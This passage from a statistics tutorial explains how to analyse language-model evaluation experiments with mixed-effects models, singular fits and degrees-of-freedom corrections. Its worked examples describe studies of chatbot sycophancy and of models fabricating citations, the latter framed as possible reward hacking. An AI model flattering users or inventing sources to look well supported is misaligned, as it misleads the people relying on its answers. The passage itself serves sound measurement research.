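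Generalized estimating equations add a working assumption about correlation within clusters, for example that any two responses to the same prompt are equally correlated. This assumption affects how the method weights the data. If it is wrong, sandwich standard errors protect against the mistake when there are many clusters. The odds ratios are population averages, like pooled ones, so they tend to be closer to 1 than those from a mixed model.

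Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used this method to compare four chatbots' consumer websites with the programming interfaces that developers use. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The 1,000 prompts served as clusters, which is plenty for sandwich errors. Klem and Peters first analyzed each chatbot separately, which doesn't require estimating the variance between language models. ChatGPT's odds of accepting the user's framing were 7.56 times as high on the website as through the programming interface (interval 6.22 to 9.20).

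In a further test, the difference between website and programming interface varied by chatbot for all four kinds of sycophancy. On moral questions, DeepSeek sided with the user, whichever party was asking, in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface and 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT showed the reverse pattern. These conclusions are sound for the four named products at the time of the study.

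The data are much weaker evidence about chatbots in general. Across all four kinds of sycophancy, the rate was higher on the website for three chatbots and lower for DeepSeek. Treating the four changes in log-odds as a sample gives an average odds ratio of 1.55, with an interval from 0.63 to 3.8. The 57,000 responses can't narrow that interval much, because its width comes from differences among four products. Klem and Peters conclude that no uniform difference generalizes across the models they tested.

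### Why Wald z tests mislead with few groups

Wald z tests take the standard error as known, but when it comes from a few language models, it is sometimes much too small by chance, and those are the experiments most likely to produce a significant result. The t distribution allows for this with a higher cutoff. If all the uncertainty comes from language models, the figures at the 5% level are:

| Language models | Correct cutoff | False positives with the z cutoff of 1.96 |
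|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 14% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 12% |
| 7 | 2.45 | 10% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 6% |

In a crossed experiment, the uncertainty comes from several sources, each with its own degrees of freedom. The Satterthwaite approximation combines them. The figure of about 11 for the threat experiment comes from the variance contributions of its scenarios, language models and runs:

(0.032 + 0.060 + 0.002)² / (0.032²/19 + 0.060²/5) ≈ 11.

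The cutoff is then 2.20. The Kenward–Roger method also enlarges the standard error to allow for uncertainty in the variances.

Different effects in one regression can need different degrees of freedom. *Statistical Analysis of Efficient Unbalanced Factorial Designs for Two-Color Microarray Experiments* makes this point about software that uses the number of leftover observations for every test. In the goal-displacement benchmark, the trap type varies across 130 scenarios, but tier has only 14 degrees of freedom, no matter how many replies the researchers score.

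These corrections can fall short when there are very few clusters. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* simulated medical trials of this kind. With four clusters, neither correction fully restored the intervals' 95% coverage in one type of regression. In another type, with ten or fewer clusters, Kenward–Roger was so strict that it almost never gave a false positive, which reduced its power.

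The R package lmerTest provides both corrections only for linear regressions, so a logistic regression of yes-no outcomes in lme4 uses z tests by default. Li and Redden (2015), in *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*, tested five ways of choosing the degrees of freedom for yes-no outcomes because there was little earlier work on how they perform with few clusters. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* notes that maximum likelihood gives a biased estimate of the variance between clusters when there are few of them. Restricted maximum likelihood reduces this bias for numerical outcomes.

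A simple alternative is to calculate one effect per language model and apply a t test to those effects, as in the recalculation of the medical sycophancy results. To compare tiers, the analyst uses one rate per language model. This approach loses some precision when language models have unequal amounts of data, and it treats the scenarios as fixed unless the analyst also resamples them. But its degrees of freedom reflect the number of language models.

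## What to do when the fuller regression is singular or fails to converge

An analyst who adds random slopes will often get a warning from lme4 that the fit did not converge or is singular. A coefficient may also grow toward infinity without any warning. These problems have different causes, and removing random slopes solves only some of them.

### Convergence warnings, singular fits and separation

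| Problem | What the analyst sees | Usual cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence warning | The optimizer may have stopped short of the best fit | Predictors on very different scales, too few iterations, or too many parameters | Rescale the predictors and refit with other optimizers |
| Singular fit | A variance of zero or a perfect correlation | Too many random effects for the number of groups, or little real variation | Find the grouping factor responsible and count its groups |
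| Separation | A huge coefficient with an even larger standard error | A condition in which the behavior never occurs, or always does | Count the misbehavior in every condition |

After fitting a regression, lme4 checks whether the likelihood is flat at the point where the optimizer stopped. With large datasets, this check can produce false convergence warnings. The function `allFit` repeats the fit with every available optimizer. If they all reach nearly the same likelihood and coefficients, the analyst can usually ignore the warning, but if they disagree, the result is unreliable. Refitting with `allFit` doesn't change the random-effects structure, so it should come before any attempt to simplify that structure.

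A singular fit has usually converged. The optimizer found the best-fitting values, but they lie at the edge of the possible range, so switching to a different optimizer seldom helps.

Separation concerns the fixed effects, so removing random slopes does not fix it. It is also easy to miss. Zain Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports a robustness check in which one odds ratio was 9.1, with an interval from below 0.001 to above a billion. The script flagged separation only when a standard error exceeded 100, but a standard error of 6 is enough to make the upper end of the interval more than ten billion times the lower end. Analysts should therefore look at the interval and the raw counts instead of relying on a flag.

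### Fabricated citations in twelve checkpoints

Naboulsi's main experiments show what a singular fit can hide. They test whether language models invent citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced. If so, during training, fabrication should rise most steeply on questions where a real source exists but is hard to recall.

The 900 questions cover law, medicine and other academic fields. A third concern well-known sources, a third concern obscure ones, and a third have no correct source. The twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a language model saved at different stages of training, come from three families, each with a base checkpoint and three later ones. Each checkpoint answered every question once under each of four prompts: the bare question, a request for at least two citations, permission to admit uncertainty, and a request for a long answer. The outcome is 1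 if the response contains a fabricated citation.

Naboulsi registered two primary regressions before collecting any data. With shorter variable names, they are

```
fabricated ~ stage * source * domain
   + (1 | family/checkpoint) + (1 | question)

fabricated ~ prompt * post_trained * source + domain
   + (1 | family/checkpoint) + (1 | question)
```

Here `source` is the kind of source a question calls for, and `family/checkpoint` gives one intercept to each family and another to each checkpoint within it. The extended regressions, which serve as a sensitivity check, add random slopes. The appendix gives the number of random effects for each grouping factor, and these random terms would match it:

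```
(1 + stage + source | family)
   + (1 + source | family:checkpoint) + (1 | question)

(1 + prompt + source | family)
   + (1 + prompt + source | family:checkpoint) + (1 | question)
```

Naboulsi fitted all four regressions twice, with and without a correction to the citation labels. All eight fits converged, but the four extended ones were singular. A principal components analysis located the problem:

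| Experiment | Grouping factor | Groups | Random effects | Dimensions supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Family | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Training stage | Checkpoint | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt | Family | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Prompt | Checkpoint | 12 | 6 | 4 |

The result for families was predictable because three groups can support at most two dimensions, however many questions they answer. The registered plan included six families, which could have supported at most five dimensions, still too few for the prompt experiment.

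The extended regressions are also not maximal. Questions have only an intercept in them, although every question meets all the stages and prompts.

### What the extra slopes changed

Naboulsi's registered rule was to take the p-values from the primary regression if the extended one was singular. The corrected data gave these estimates, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Term | Primary | Extended |
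|---|---|---|
| Stage × obscure source | 0.08 (0.054) | 0.12 (0.057) |
| Obscure vs well-known source, base checkpoints | 0.26 (0.143) | 0.19 (0.217) |
| Stage | 0.88 (0.173) | 0.89 (0.276) |
| Request for citations × post-training | 4.62 (0.374) | 5.61 (0.750) |
| Permission to admit uncertainty × post-training | 1.29 (0.302) | 2.22 (0.879) |

The first row is the registered test of whether fabrication rises faster for obscure sources. In the extended regression, the estimate is about twice its standard error, which would normally be significant. It counts as null because Naboulsi tested five hypotheses together and applied the Holm correction. This p-value was the third smallest of the five, so the correction multiplied it by three, from about 0.042 to 0.125 in the extended regression and from 0.120 to 0.360 in the primary one. The random effects do make a difference here, because without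 the correction the result would be significant in the extended regression but not in the primary one.

The standard error of this interaction hardly changed, but it is probably still too small because, if the random terms are as shown above, neither regression lets the interaction vary between families. When Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, two of them from a fourth family, the estimate in the primary regression fell from 0.084 to −0.071. This was a shift of almost three of the original standard errors, even though 12 of the 15 checkpoints were the same. The new estimate strengthened the conclusion that fabrication does not rise faster for obscure sources, but the first interval had understated how far the estimate could move.

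The last row of the table shows how much a missing slope can matter. In the extended regression, the effect of permission to admit uncertainty had a standard deviation of 1.21 across checkpoints. The interaction compares three base checkpoints with nine post-trained ones, so that variation alone gives it a standard error of

√(1.21²/3 + 1.21²/9) = 0.81.

Combining this with the 0.302 from the primary regression gives about 0.86, close to the 0.879 from the extended regression. The Holm-adjusted p-value rose from 0.00004 to 0.023. It would be about 0.06 using a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom (for 12 checkpoints in two groups).

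Naboulsi's rule discards this slope because the fit is singular. But the singularity was mainly in the family factor, and the slope that mattered was the one across checkpoints, where the data showed large variation. A rule that returns to random intercepts alone after any singular fit removes well-supported slopes along with unsupported ones.

### A p-value of 2 × 10⁻³⁴ from three base checkpoints

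Naboulsi's strongest result is that requesting citations lowered the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 15.8% to 2.5% in base checkpoints but raised it from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained checkpoints. The Holm-adjusted p-value for this difference is 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

The comparison includes only three base checkpoints, whose rates changed by −7.4, −9.8 and −22.8 percentage points, an average of −13.3 with a standard error of 4.8. The rate for the nine post-trained checkpoints rose by 29.4 points. Even if all nine had responded identically, the difference of 42.7 points would have a t statistic of 8.9 with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is good evidence for so few checkpoints, and the direction is very probably the same for others like them. The published p-value is much smaller because its calculation assumes that every checkpoint in a group responds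 to the prompt in the same way.

The fourth base checkpoint, Qwen2.5-72B, did not respond like the other three. The request for citations raised its fabrication rate from 47.8% to 71.7%. Adding it and two post-trained checkpoints changed the interaction's odds ratio, which applies to questions about well-known sources, as follows:

| Regression | Twelve checkpoints | Fifteen checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
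| Primary | 101.6 (48.8 to 211.3) | 6.75 (4.91 to 9.29) |
| Extended, singular | 273.9 (62.9 to 1,191.8) | 106.4 |

The new estimate from the primary regression is far outside that regression's original interval, while the new estimate from the extended regression is well inside its own. In this case the extended regression gave the more realistic interval, even though it was singular.

The primary estimate fell so far because groups that rarely show the behavior carry little weight, as in the medical sycophancy study. The citation prompt produced almost no fabrications in two of the original base checkpoints, while Qwen2.5-72B fabricated often under both prompts, so it dominates the estimate. The regression's odds ratio for the effect on base checkpoints became 1.54, indicating more fabrication, even though fabrication fell in three of the four checkpoints.

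### Three ways to simplify

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* took the same route as Naboulsi and returned to random intercepts. The researchers gave familiar Mandarin words new meanings in the prompt, such as "apple means bus", and counted how often nine language models used the new meaning in a translation. They tried replacing the intercept for each language model with

```
(0 + context | model) + (0 + frame | model)
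   + (0 + source_frequency | model)
```

where `context` is whether the sentence suits the old or the new meaning, `frame` is the wording that introduces the rule, and `source_frequency` is how common the Mandarin word is. These factors have two, five and three levels, so the formula requires 3 + 15 + 6 = 24 variances and correlations from nine language models. Each of the three terms can also represent a language model's overall tendency to use new meanings, so the same variation appears three times in the regression. A singular fit was likely from the start. The researchers tried two versions, which differed only in their other random intercepts. A single slope for context, `(1 + context | model)`, would have needed three parameters.

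The published regression gives an odds ratio of 8.26 for context, with an interval from 7.77 to 8.79. When calculated from the paper's rates, the odds ratios for the seven language models outside the Qwen family range from 2.9 for GPT-5.5 to about 17 for Gemma-3-27B. Treating those seven as a sample gives an average of 6.8, with an interval from 3.7 to 12.5. As in the earlier recalculations, using pooled rates pulls these odds ratios toward 1. The effect of context is clearly real and has the same direction in all seven, but the published interval is much too narrow to describe the effect in other language models.

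Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) simplified their random-effects structure step by step in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They studied how citations affect which of two answers to a scientific question a judge prefers. Their larger dataset has 12,249 comparisons by human researchers, and four language models judged the same pairs in both orders. The starting structure let the effects of five features, such as the number and diversity of citations, vary by pair of answering language models, by subject and by type of question. They removed terms until the fit was no longer singular, then used AIC to simplify it further. The final structure kept many random slopes but no correlations between random effects.

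Pruning keeps much more of the variation than going back to random intercepts alone, but it produced a different structure for each judge. The effect of citation count can vary between pairs of answering language models in the regressions for Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, but not in those for Llama and the human judges. With Llama as judge, one more standard deviation of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by a significant 2.1 percentage points, while with Gemma it raised the chance by 1.4 points, which was not significant. Pruning may explain part of this difference in significance, because Llama's interval leaves out the variation in the citation effect between model pairs and Gemma's includes it.

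The human preference for diverse citations is also borderline, at 1.8 points with a p-value of 0.043. The regression for this effect has no slope for diversity across the 25 subjects, and the p-value is not adjusted for the search that removed that slope. A registered hypothesis about citation diversity would have justified keeping it.

Each language model judged every pair of answers twice, once in each order, but even the starting structure had no random effect linking the two judgments. If the two judgments always agreed, omitting this effect would make the standard errors too small by a factor of up to √2. Removing terms cannot correct the omission, so the analyst has to check the starting structure against the experiment's design.

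Other researchers fit several random-effects structures and report that the results agree. This agreement is reassuring only if at least one structure includes the random slope for the factor under test. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used three structures, and none of them included that slope.

### What an estimated variance of zero means

A singular fit means that the data are insufficient to estimate some variance or correlation in the regression. The true variance may still be greater than zero.

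The translation study used one prompt that told the language model to ignore new word meanings and another that told it to use them. The effect of this instruction obviously varied between language models, yet the regression that allowed it to vary was singular. In sentences that suited the old meaning, changing from the first prompt to the second raised GPT-5.5's use of the new meaning from 2.3% to 99.7%, an odds ratio of more than 10,000. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B, it rose only from 4.3% to 7.7%, an odds ratio of about 1.8.

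A variance can also come out as zero by chance. Suppose the team in the threat experiment takes five runs per cell, so that noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.35 to each language model's estimated response to the threat. The estimated slope variance is zero whenever the observed responses happen to vary no more than noise alone would make them. If the responses follow a normal distribution, the probability of this is approximately:

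| True standard deviation of the slopes | 3 language models | 6 language models | 12 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 37% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 9% | 1% |

With three language models, the regression often estimates even a large variance as zero. With 12, an estimate of zero is fairly good evidence against a standard deviation of 0.6 but weak evidence against one of 0.3.

Dropping the slope is unsafe even when its estimated standard deviation is zero, because in normal samples the error in the average is independent of how much the observations vary. A set of language models with unusually uniform responses is no more likely than any other set to have an average response close to the true one. If the true standard deviation is 0.6, a test without the slope gives a false positive in about 32% of the experiments with a zero estimate, the same rate as in the other experiments.

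Keeping the slope doesn't help either when its estimated variance is exactly zero, because the regression then gives the same standard error for the threat's effect as one without the slope. The analyst needs a method that allows for uncertainty about the variance, such as a Bayesian prior or a t test on one effect per language model. Adding more language models to the experiment would help most.

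If the slope for the threat has a clearly positive variance and the fit is singular only because of a correlation or a control variable, the standard error for the threat still accounts for variation in the threat's effect. Naboulsi's prompt experiment seems to be such a case, although its three families are still a weak basis for claims about new families.

### An order of simplification to register in advance

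Analysts who choose a random-effects structure after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, choose the one that makes their effect significant. Registering the structure in advance prevents this, and Naboulsi did more than most by registering the formulas, the corrections and the rule for choosing between regressions. But the registration was written for 23 checkpoints in six families, and the first analysis included only 12 in three. A plan should specify what happens to the random effects if the number of groups changes.

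The preregistration should also specify methods that the team has enough computing time to run. Naboulsi had registered intervals based on 10,000 simulated refits, then found that they would take about 19,200 hours of computing, summed over parallel processes, and reported Wald intervals instead. A test fit on simulated data would have revealed both the computing time required and the singularity in the family factor.

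For an experiment like the one with the threat, a team could register this order:

1. Name the effect under test, the population it should apply to, and the slopes that its test requires. Give a grouping factor with G groups no more than G − 1 random effects, and treat a factor with only two or three groups as fixed.
2. After a warning, check for separation, rescale the predictors and try other optimizers without changing the structure.
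3. Remove the correlations between random effects.
4. Remove slopes for factors that are not under test, beginning with interactions and with the grouping factor that has the fewest groups.
5. Keep the slopes for the factor under test. If the estimated variance of one is zero, take the main result from a Bayesian regression with a registered prior or from a t test on one effect per group.
6. Publish the estimate and standard error from every step.

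Applied to Naboulsi's prompt experiment, this order could lead to

```
fabricated ~ prompt * post_trained * source + domain + family
   + diag(1 + prompt | checkpoint)
   + diag(1 + prompt * post_trained | question)
```

This structure has 12 variances and no correlations, whereas the extended regression has 43 variances and correlations. It keeps the checkpoint slopes that doubled the standard error and adds the question slopes that both of Naboulsi's regressions lack. The result would apply to other checkpoints from these three families, but a claim about new families would require testing more families.

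Barr and colleagues would accept removing correlations and giving priority to the tested slope. They would be less comfortable with the fourth step if the same regression tests several hypotheses, because a control variable for one hypothesis may be the subject of another. In that case, they would prefer a separate regression for each hypothesis. They might also object to treating families as fixed in a paper that draws conclusions about language models in general.

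Bates and colleagues would object mainly to the fifth step, because it can reduce power, and they would distrust any fixed list of steps. A team that shares this view can register a likelihood ratio test for the slope, with a lenient threshold, and accept a somewhat higher risk of false positives.

Naboulsi defends random intercepts on the grounds that slopes estimated from a few families are unstable, and that in a logistic regression a slope may absorb variation that belongs to the fixed interaction. The instability is real, which is why the first step sets a limit. But the data show no sign of the absorption, because both the registered interaction and the effect of requesting citations became larger when the slopes were included. The slopes mainly increased the uncertainty, and the larger standard error is more credible for a claim about untested checkpoints.
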